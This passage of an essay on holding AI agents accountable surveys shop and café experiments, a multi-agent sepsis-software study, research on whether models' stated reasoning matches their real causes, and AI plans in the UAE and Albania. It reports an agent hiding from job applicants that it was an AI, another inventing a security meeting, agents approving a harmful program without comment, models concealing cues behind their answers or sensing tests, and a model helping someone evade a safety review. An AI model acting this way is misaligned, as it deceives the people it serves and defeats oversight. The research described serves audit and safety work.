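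The shop lost money. Claudius gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them, and gave some items away. When tungsten cubes became fashionable in the office, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from cubes that it bought and then sold at a loss. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

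Customers could see some of these mistakes too. One employee asked why the shop offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. On a can that cost $2.40 and sold for $3, the discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss on nearly every sale. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

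The criticism was correct, it reached the decision-maker immediately, and Claudius publicly committed to a general rule. Schauer would expect such a commitment to have some force, but Claudius abandoned it within a week. Memory was probably one cause. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process, so Claudius worked partly from notes, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the experiment's main difficulties. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

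The notes could be wrong. On 1 April Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It later wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security staff had told it, in a meeting, that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Anthropic could be sure because its own staff would have been there, but it still does not know what triggered the episode.

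### An AI manager and a checklist

The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the company moved Claudius to newer models, gave it software for tracking customers and orders, and let it always see what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Claudius also got a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and each refund or credit gave up the whole price. It refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

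An owner who tracked only discounts could have thought the shop was giving away less money when it was giving away more. Suppose it went from 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $25 a month to 20 discounts and 30 refunds. The monthly cost would rise from $750 to $850. Anthropic doesn't give the actual amounts, but it thinks the business may have recovered in spite of its manager, Seymour Cash, who ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A legislature that checks an agency's records with the agency's own model risks missing mistakes for the same reason.

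A simple procedure helped more. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. Prices rose and delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic describes procedures as a kind of institutional memory. Claudius had to run the check for each new request, whereas the employee's argument against discounts could affect later sales only if Claudius considered it again. It is hard to tell how much the procedure contributed to the improvement, because Anthropic also changed the models and the instructions, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

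Open messages did allow one quick correction. An employee proposed that the shop agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. A single message was enough because the plan plainly broke a rule that a reader happened to know.

But Claudius also took direction from people with no right to give it, and being easy to redirect is useful only if the institution can tell who is entitled to redirect it. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that the colleague who had made the suggestion was now the chief executive, and the experiment's overseers had to take back control. In a similar shop at the Wall Street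 Journal, reporters persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

### A store, a café and fifteen start-ups

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a company announcement, reports that the store was still losing money in September, as was a café Andon Labs had opened in Stockholm. Rent and wages are high at both, so the losses don't show that Luna managed badly, but anyone could check Luna's forecast without reading its messages.

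The owners found other problems by looking at what Luna was doing. Luna decided not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The reason showed that Luna had put recruitment ahead of candour, whereas the decision alone might have looked like an oversight. Luna also saw a camera image of an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," said Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, in an NBC News report that Claw Times quotes.

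The owners' access did not help when nobody thought to look. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy was on file throughout, but Luna did not apply it. The handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, according to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs had asked it to look at its policies, and people then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

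Accounts disagree about whether Luna had warned the worker. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports repeated warnings before the recommendation. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that Luna let the lateness continue without warning the worker. Both could be true if the warnings came only after Andon Labs stepped in. Andon Labs can settle the question from its logs, but the public has to choose between reporters, even though this store gets far more press attention than most employers.

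*On Running a Real Business*, Luna's blog post for Andon Market, responds to a request for logs that would separate the agent's decisions from those of people. Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is unsure about strategy. This arrangement can catch only problems that the agent recognises, so it would not consult the Board about a policy it had forgotten.

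Staff at a café in Stockholm found an AI agent's mistakes without reading any reasons. Andon Labs had given the agent, called Mona, a lease, a budget and full authority over the café's operations (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). Spoilage was a sensible reason to avoid fresh tomatoes, but the baristas knew how to make a sandwich and could see that canned ones were a mistake.

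A test in December 2026 shows when a reason can give owners information that the totals leave out. Andon Labs had three leading models each start five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and run them for 77 hours without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. All fifteen businesses lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but won because it lost the least, $89.

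*AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item from 新智元, reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs, it adds, attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The losses and sales alone would fit a model that tried, failed and lost little money. Astra's reason shows that the scoring rewarded not trying, so an owner who wanted working businesses could change the scoring.

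### Teams in which no agent answered for the result

Most of these businesses had one agent in charge, so their owners knew whose messages to read. When many agents share a job, the combined work may have a fault even if each agent does its own part well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. In the two software tasks, each team's project manager divided the work into eight parts for eight programmers, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

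In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set two conflicting goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A program that met the second goal could treat at most 14 people and would miss at least half of the cases.

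Some agent therefore had to choose which goal mattered more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In the second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. With one older model, teams that wrote consulting proposals also scored worse on ethics than single agents did, but the gaps were less consistent with the other models. An owner could not have predicted how a team would behave by testing the model alone or by testing the team on a different task.

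To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and check whether any agent had run the finished sepsis program on real data, seen that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did less of all three. Some agents that saw the harm wrote that another agent should fix it, some argued that it did not need fixing, and some signed off without comment. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological studies of bystanders in emergencies. They point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since agents that exceed their instructions can also do harm.

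Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, discovering and fixing, the gap fell to 4 points. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so most of that gap must have another cause.

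The researchers also changed how the teams worked. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement scored above the ordinary team on safety, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

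The safety lead was a programmer that the project manager made responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to edit any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made each programmer more cautious, since it raised scores on the sepsis task without leading to more testing. The lead and the document worked most reliably together. The lead alone made almost no difference on the news task.

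The group chat's effect was unpredictable. On the sepsis task, it closed most of the gap when the agents ran on Mythos Preview but gave no improvement when they ran on Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the project manager.

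All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built from other companies' models might behave differently. Anthropic also employs two of the researchers. The study uses the single agent's balance between safety and cost as its target. A team with both a lead and a document caught more cases than a single agent, but treating each extra patient costs $3,500 more than discharging them. A hospital would have to decide for itself how many unnecessary treatments to pay for.

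### Whose reasons to record

Each programmer in the sepsis team could have given a true reason for its own work, such as that its part read the patients' ages correctly and passed its tests. Eight such reasons would not explain why the finished program sent people with sepsis home, because no agent decided that it should. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and better records of each agent's work would not solve it in this case.

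A duty to explain every decision would also miss much of what went wrong. If nobody tests the whole program, there may be no reason to record, and an agent that sees the harm but approves the program without comment leaves none either. The duty would work better if whoever is responsible for the combined result had to write a statement before the program went into use. For the sepsis program, a useful statement would give the number of cases the program missed in a test on real data and explain why that number was acceptable.

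Whoever writes this statement also needs the authority to change the program. The safety lead had that authority, but Robodebt's tribunal members could only explain the scheme's fault, not fix it. In a benefits office, one agent might summarise medical letters, another apply the rule and a third write to claimants. A lead agent could compare their combined decisions with those from the first year and write the statement, but an official should still approve it, because parliament can question the official and remove the minister who appointed them.

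The other agents' records would still help trace a fault once somebody knew the result was bad. They should show which agent first noticed a problem, whom it told and what happened next. Software can search such records quickly, as it did with the study's transcripts. But that software started with the number of cases each program had missed. An inspector looking for unknown faults would have a harder job, which is another reason to require a test of the whole system.

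### From a shop to a ministry

An owner could read a shop's few dozen daily decisions in an hour. If a benefits office decided 100,000 claims a year and each decision took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 16,700 hours, which is a year's work for roughly ten full-time inspectors. Reading the 2.6 million disability claims that American state agencies reviewed in 2005 would take about 250 inspectors. Governments could afford either, and reading a sample would cost less, so the number of decisions is probably not the most important difference between a shop and a benefits office.

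Profit gives a shop's owner a regular measure of most of what the shop is meant to do, while no single number shows whether a benefits office is paying the right people. The shop's owner, Anthropic, also lost money from the shop's mistakes. Customers had no reason to complain about a discount, but Anthropic had a reason to change the instructions and the power to do so. In a benefits office, people wrongly refused benefits have no power over the system, and those who could change it may save money by leaving it alone.

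Authority over a public institution is also divided, often deliberately. Anthropic could rewrite Seymour Cash's instructions at any time, without consulting customers or waiting for a court. A minister with the same freedom could correct drift within a day but could cause it just as easily. Claimants would not know which rule would apply next week. Notice periods and appeals slow down corrections, but they also protect people from bad ones.

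The shops' owners may not keep their advantage for long. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the platform it uses to run its businesses, through a waiting list. According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of unattended AI businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. An owner with hundreds of such businesses would have to rely on the monitoring system to select which messages a person reads.

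## Experiments on whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

The messages that a monitoring system picks out for an owner are useful only if they give the agents' real reasons. This is the second of the five steps, and it is a special problem with AI because a language model can write a fluent reason for a decision that had a different cause. The model reaches the decision through numerical activity that nobody reads directly, then writes its explanation word by word, like any other text. Training tends to reward explanations that people find convincing, and nothing forces an explanation to match the activity behind the decision.

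People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Schauer accepts that many judges justify results they reached on other grounds, and Robodebt's officials called averaging a last resort when it wasn't. But researchers can rerun a model, unlike a judge, on the same case with one fact changed, and they have used this to measure how often explanations leave out something that affected the decision.

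### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues ran the basic experiment in 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that the hints swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models that write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before answering. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they exploited it more but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

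Young extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a cue and then with each of five written cues pointing to the same wrong answer. (A sixth cue, which reordered the answers, rarely worked.) The models switched to that wrong answer in 10,276 of the runs with written cues, about a third. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly depended on the cue in 70% of these 10,276 runs, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more open about relying on the cue.

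A looser method, which counted most explicit mentions of a cue as acknowledgements, gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 83%. The two methods' results differed most for cues that appealed to someone's opinion or to the model's own past.

| Cue | Reasoning openly depended on it, % | Looser method, % |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
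| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key that someone obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often seems to have argued for the answer on other grounds. An inspector who searched the benefits office's files for key words would make the same mistake as the looser method. The top row matters most for the office, because its system uses past decisions as a guide. If the result carries over, the system's reasoning is least likely to acknowledge the influence of those decisions, even though they are behind the slow tightening of "substantially limits".

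The models' final answers were much less informative than their reasoning. A simple word search found the cue mentioned in the reasoning about 88% of the time and in the answer about 29% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but that may be too strong, because the instructions asked for exactly one choice and answering such a question requires little explanation. Still, an office that kept only its letters and discarded the reasoning behind them could lose most of the evidence of what influenced its decisions.

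These figures do not show that models became more candid after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, but Young's cues were more explicit, the judging was different, and the provider may have updated the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that the rate also depends on how a cue reaches the model. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so a few answers may have changed by chance, and reasoning that left out the cue in those cases would have been accurate.

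More recent models still leave important factors out of their stated reasons. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined how GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 made decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. When the researchers edited the cases, the models' rationales omitted some changes that strongly affected the decisions and stressed other factors that had little effect. The paper cautions that a changed number is easier to name than a change in the wording of a case. In the first stage of the test, between 92% and 100% of each model's rationales fell under one label, "expected value", so an auditor would learn almost nothing from counting reasons of that kind.

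Written reasoning may also become less complete as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Predicting the next decision

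Planted cues are becoming less useful as a test because leading models now seldom follow them. They also show only whether an explanation leaves out one thing the researchers chose. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead test whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. An official reading a refusal letter needs to make a similar prediction about how the office will treat the next claimant.

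They gave 18 models short descriptions of real or realistic cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. The researchers then found another case in the same data that differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

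gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean they could predict every answer, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made their predictions worse.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was highest for predicting diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. The low gain on moral dilemmas is discouraging for a benefits office, whose hardest claims require judging how much hardship the law should recognise.

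Explanations misled every predictor in about 6 to 9% of cases with the leading models and about 15% with the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, killing the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who read only the first explanation would have found the principle respectable, but in Schauer's terms, both models broke a commitment they had just made.

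In predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes of race, sex or age made no difference, so the explanations were not mainly a cover for prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the main problem is that models struggle to describe how they weigh the facts that matter most. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, because no one can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For the model Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78%, but the explanations produced a gain of 36%.

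The predictors in this experiment were all AI models, which may read explanations differently from claimants or members of parliament. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human readers as well as AI models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

Providers may be able to train models to give truer reasons about some influences. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers. With planted cues, this raised a monitor's score by 35 points, but on more general questions it improved predictions by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over from cues that argued for an answer to cues that argued against one. Models can apparently learn to disclose a known kind of influence without disclosing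 others much more often. This limits the training's value to inspectors, who most need to learn about influences that nobody has thought to train for.

### Rerunning a thousand refusals

An inspector who doubts a reason can test it by changing the fact it cites. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. An AI investigator looks through a model's responses for odd behaviour, proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

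In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a piece of code that picked a random whole number from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the code's two settings, "max" and "min", had misled it, because the settings did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Another investigation examined why a model had helped an employee covertly get around a safety review. It traced the behaviour to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A minister could readily approve an instruction like that, and no single letter from the office would show the instruction's effect.

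Suppose an inspector takes 1,000 claims that the benefits office refused, each time giving the lack of a hospital letter as the reason. She adds to each file a hospital letter that repeats the family doctor's findings, changes nothing else, and has the same version of the system decide again. It grants 600 of the claims and still refuses 400.

She should first check how many of the 600 changes could be due to chance. If she reruns the 1,000 files unchanged and the system grants 30 of them, roughly 30 of the 600 might have changed anyway. Running each file several times would give a better estimate. The other 570 or so are good evidence that the missing letter mattered.

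The other 400 reasons could still be true if there was another sufficient reason for each refusal. A claimant might have had no hospital letter and also have earned too much to qualify. Either fact was enough for a refusal, so supplying the letter could not have changed the result.

The inspector can test this by reading the 400 new letters. Suppose 250 of them give earnings as the reason, and the files support it. She lowers the earnings in those files as well, and the system grants 240 of the claims. The original letters to these people were true but incomplete. A claimant might wait four months for a hospital letter only to lose again over her earnings, so the office should list every ground that would have been enough on its own to refuse the claim.

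This leaves 160 refusals. The inspector now changes facts that no letter mentioned. When she changes the claimants' addresses from villages to a city, the system grants 90 of the 160 claims. The address had affected those decisions, but the office had never given it as a reason. The other 70 refusals remain unexplained. Perhaps several facts together led to them, or the added hospital letter conflicted with something else in the file.

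She should run the same address test on the 600. The system might have refused some of them only because they lacked a hospital letter and also lived in a village. Changing either fact would then reverse the decision, so the stated reason would pass the first test without revealing the bias.

These experiments are cheap to run. Karvonen and colleagues report that a full investigation, with 5 to 15 different edits, costs $1 to $2, and that a cheaper investigating model could do it for less than a tenth of that. At $2 each, investigating 1,000 files would cost $2,000, though long medical files would cost more. The AI investigator's account of the cause is often partly wrong, so the researchers rely only on the measured results of its edits, and an inspector would be wise to do the same.

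Reruns have limits that more funding wouldn't remove. The office must have kept the complete file and still have access to the version of the model that made the decision. The edited file must be plausible, and it should look like an ordinary claim, because some models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. An inspector can also test only the details she thinks to change.

### Reading a model's internal activity

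If researchers could read the activity inside a model that produces a decision, they would not have to rely on the model's explanation or guess which fact to edit. Interpretability research tries to make this possible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen.

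*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of a model. One copy turns a snapshot of the activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a short description. The other reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. The two copies are trained to bring the reconstructed numbers close to the originals, so the description has to contain real information about the activity.

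Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The method also picked up signs that the model suspected a test when its written reasoning did not mention one.

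The descriptions can also contain made-up details. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. That may be reliable enough for a researcher looking for leads, but it is hardly enough to support a claimant's appeal.

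Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help answer an inspector's main question, which is whether changing a particular fact would change the behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict the effect. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the fact and the behaviour, but the translation method explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Several of the researchers had helped develop the tools, which makes the result more convincing.

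The test covered only questions that a rerun could answer, and these tools may be most useful for other questions. For example, no simple edit shows whether the benefits office's system treats inspectors' cases differently because it suspects an inspection. But researchers have no reliable way to check the tools' answers to questions like that.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

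A public office that rents its model can usually rerun claims through it, but only the provider can see the model's internal activity. To examine that activity, an auditor would need the provider's permission and probably help from its staff.

### What an untrue reason costs

Untrue reasons can lead people to correct the wrong thing. Suppose parliament reads the office's letters and abolishes the requirement for a hospital letter. Most of the 600 people in the inspector's first group would get their allowance. The office would still refuse the 90 villagers because of their addresses, and would give a different reason in their letters. Parliament would have taken a year to pass the law, and members might well think it had solved the problem.

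If the office granted 50% of claims from cities and 35% from villages, a statistician could spot a possible problem without reading any reasons. The totals would not show whether the system counted a village address against people or whether villagers made weaker claims, perhaps because they live further from hospitals. Rerunning the same claims with only the address changed can distinguish these explanations. Together, totals and reruns can largely replace truthful reasons when an office makes thousands of similar decisions from written files.

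These experiments help much less with decisions an institution makes only once, such as choosing a new aim or awarding a large contract. A researcher could rerun the system that made the choice, but would have no group of similar cases in which to spot a problem, and the effects of the choice might take years to appear.

Even an unreliable reason can save an inspector work by suggesting which changes to test first. A file with 40 facts has 40 single changes to test and 780 pairs. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predictors slightly more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The difference was 2 to 4 percentage points of gain. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and found no sign of such an advantage. An auditor could therefore ask an independent model for an explanation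 instead, and it would probably be almost as useful.

A legislator who wants true reasons should also require the means to test them. The office would have to keep each file as the system received it, along with the system's written reasoning, and keep the version that decided the claim available. It would also have to let an outside inspector choose which facts to change in each test. Without these, the legislator could establish that the letters were clear and consistent, but not that they were true.

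## The Emirates and Albania: whether people who are given reasons could act on them

Suppose an inspector has rerun the benefits office's refusals and shown that village addresses count against claimants. Parliament now knows the real reason for those decisions, but the villagers gain nothing until somebody orders a change and the change takes effect. This is the last of the five steps, and it depends on who holds power over the institution. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Albania help to test this step because their governments have announced unusually large roles for AI. The UAE plans to move half of its federal government's work to AI agents within two years, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. Both governments have announced much more than they have done, so the evidence is mostly about who could correct a mistake, not about how well AI governs.

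### Half a government in two years

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that AI agents would take over 50% of government sectors and services, with "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aims include lower costs and faster services, and AI would also evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. Official statements and press reports variously describe this as half of sectors, services, operations or tasks. They don't explain how to count it, so a form for changing an address and the power to refuse a visa might each count as one service.

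The cabinet approved the first services in May. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* names only four categories, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These cover almost everyone and give little indication of what AI would decide. Middle East AI News gives tax auditing and procurement as examples of the early work. It also reports that the government unveiled four working agents in May, and that 50 federal entities began 90-day sprints in June to build their own. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 officials attended a workshop in August on extending the project to policy and long-term planning, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". Dubai has its own programme, which will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 of the emirate's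 entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

By late November the cabinet had also approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal entities can build and run agents. Seventeen partners had joined it, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) still describes the 50% as a goal. The published milestones count agents, partners and trainees instead of decisions, so they do not show how much of the government is already run by AI.

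The way the UAE judges its officials matters more to whether they will correct faults than any of these numbers. For two years it will assess ministers, directors general and entities partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. Each ministry's team, headed by the minister, also sets its own targets and indicators. An official who found a fault and paused an agent would slow the work that his superiors measure. The plan does call for a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance and impact. That assessment could reveal faults, particularly if somebody outside the team did it.

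Caputo's trigger requires an agency to give notice before a material change to its system. If agents improve "in real time" by adjusting themselves continuously, there may be no single change to announce, and residents would learn of a new standard only when it affected them.

### What a resident could do with a reason

A page explaining the project to the public (UAE Government, 2026) promises clear governance frameworks, privacy protection and "human support when needed", but it does not mention a right to an explanation or an appeal. The guide for designing the services is available only in Arabic, although most residents are foreigners. The cabinet has been more specific about health care. In May it approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in that field, which is to cover legal liability and patients' rights.

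The existing ways to complain presumably remain. For example, a company can already ask the federal tax authority to reconsider a decision, and can later go to court. But Robodebt showed how easily a department can keep using a method despite losing case after case. To change the rule, a resident would need help from someone with authority over it.

The Federal National Council, the UAE's 40-member consultative assembly, is the obvious body through which people could act on the reasons they are given. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members, and an electoral college of selected citizens elects the others. Foreign residents cannot vote for its members. The council can debate bills and question ministers, but the government can enact a law over its objections. Neither cabinet announcement gives the council a role in the AI project.

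The UAE's leaders could probably have an agent changed within days if they disliked what it was doing, much as Anthropic could rewrite its shopkeeper's instructions. They face few vetoes like those in the example of the House, the Senate and the president, where one party that liked the drift could block everyone else. The fifth step is therefore easy for them and nearly impossible for everybody else. A resident's reason leads to a correction if it reaches somebody senior who agrees with it.

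The rulers have some motive to agree, because the UAE wants to attract workers and investors, who can leave. It designed some of the first services for them. The motive is strongest for the people the country most wants to keep. A software company that loses a licence unfairly can threaten to move its staff elsewhere, but a labourer who loses a work permit has very little bargaining power.

### Albania's minister for tenders

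Albania has elections, an opposition and a constitutional court, through which people outside the government could force a correction. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement. Diella was already answering questions on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). He also said that procurement decisions would gradually pass to Diella and that all public money spent through tenders would be "100% legible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

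The government did not publish details of how this would work. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes the lack of details about the software but says it would probably decide, at least partly, which bids win. *Government by AI* (2025), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, adds that it was unclear who would explain Diella's decisions or answer for its errors. Formally, Rama would answer for the errors, since the president's decree made him directly responsible for Diella. Caputo's distinction applies here, because Albanians could identify the person responsible but could not find out what he was responsible for.

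In practice, Diella may not have decided any tenders. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, May 2026) concluded that the state's IT agency would buy a different AI system for procurement, and called the announcements "border-line PR communication". The agency had not answered Brojka's questions. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) alleges that Diella was a smokescreen for embezzlement. Most of what Brojka found can be explained more simply if Rama announced the AI minister before anyone had built it.

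Amendments to Albanian law in 2024 had already allowed AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. They do not specify what kind of AI, how officials would check it or which institution would be liable for its errors. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society groups, found the same gap in the country's wider rules on AI, which give technical guidance but set no clear legal duties and no mechanism for oversight. The government put a national AI strategy out for consultation in August 2025 and still had not adopted it in May 2026.

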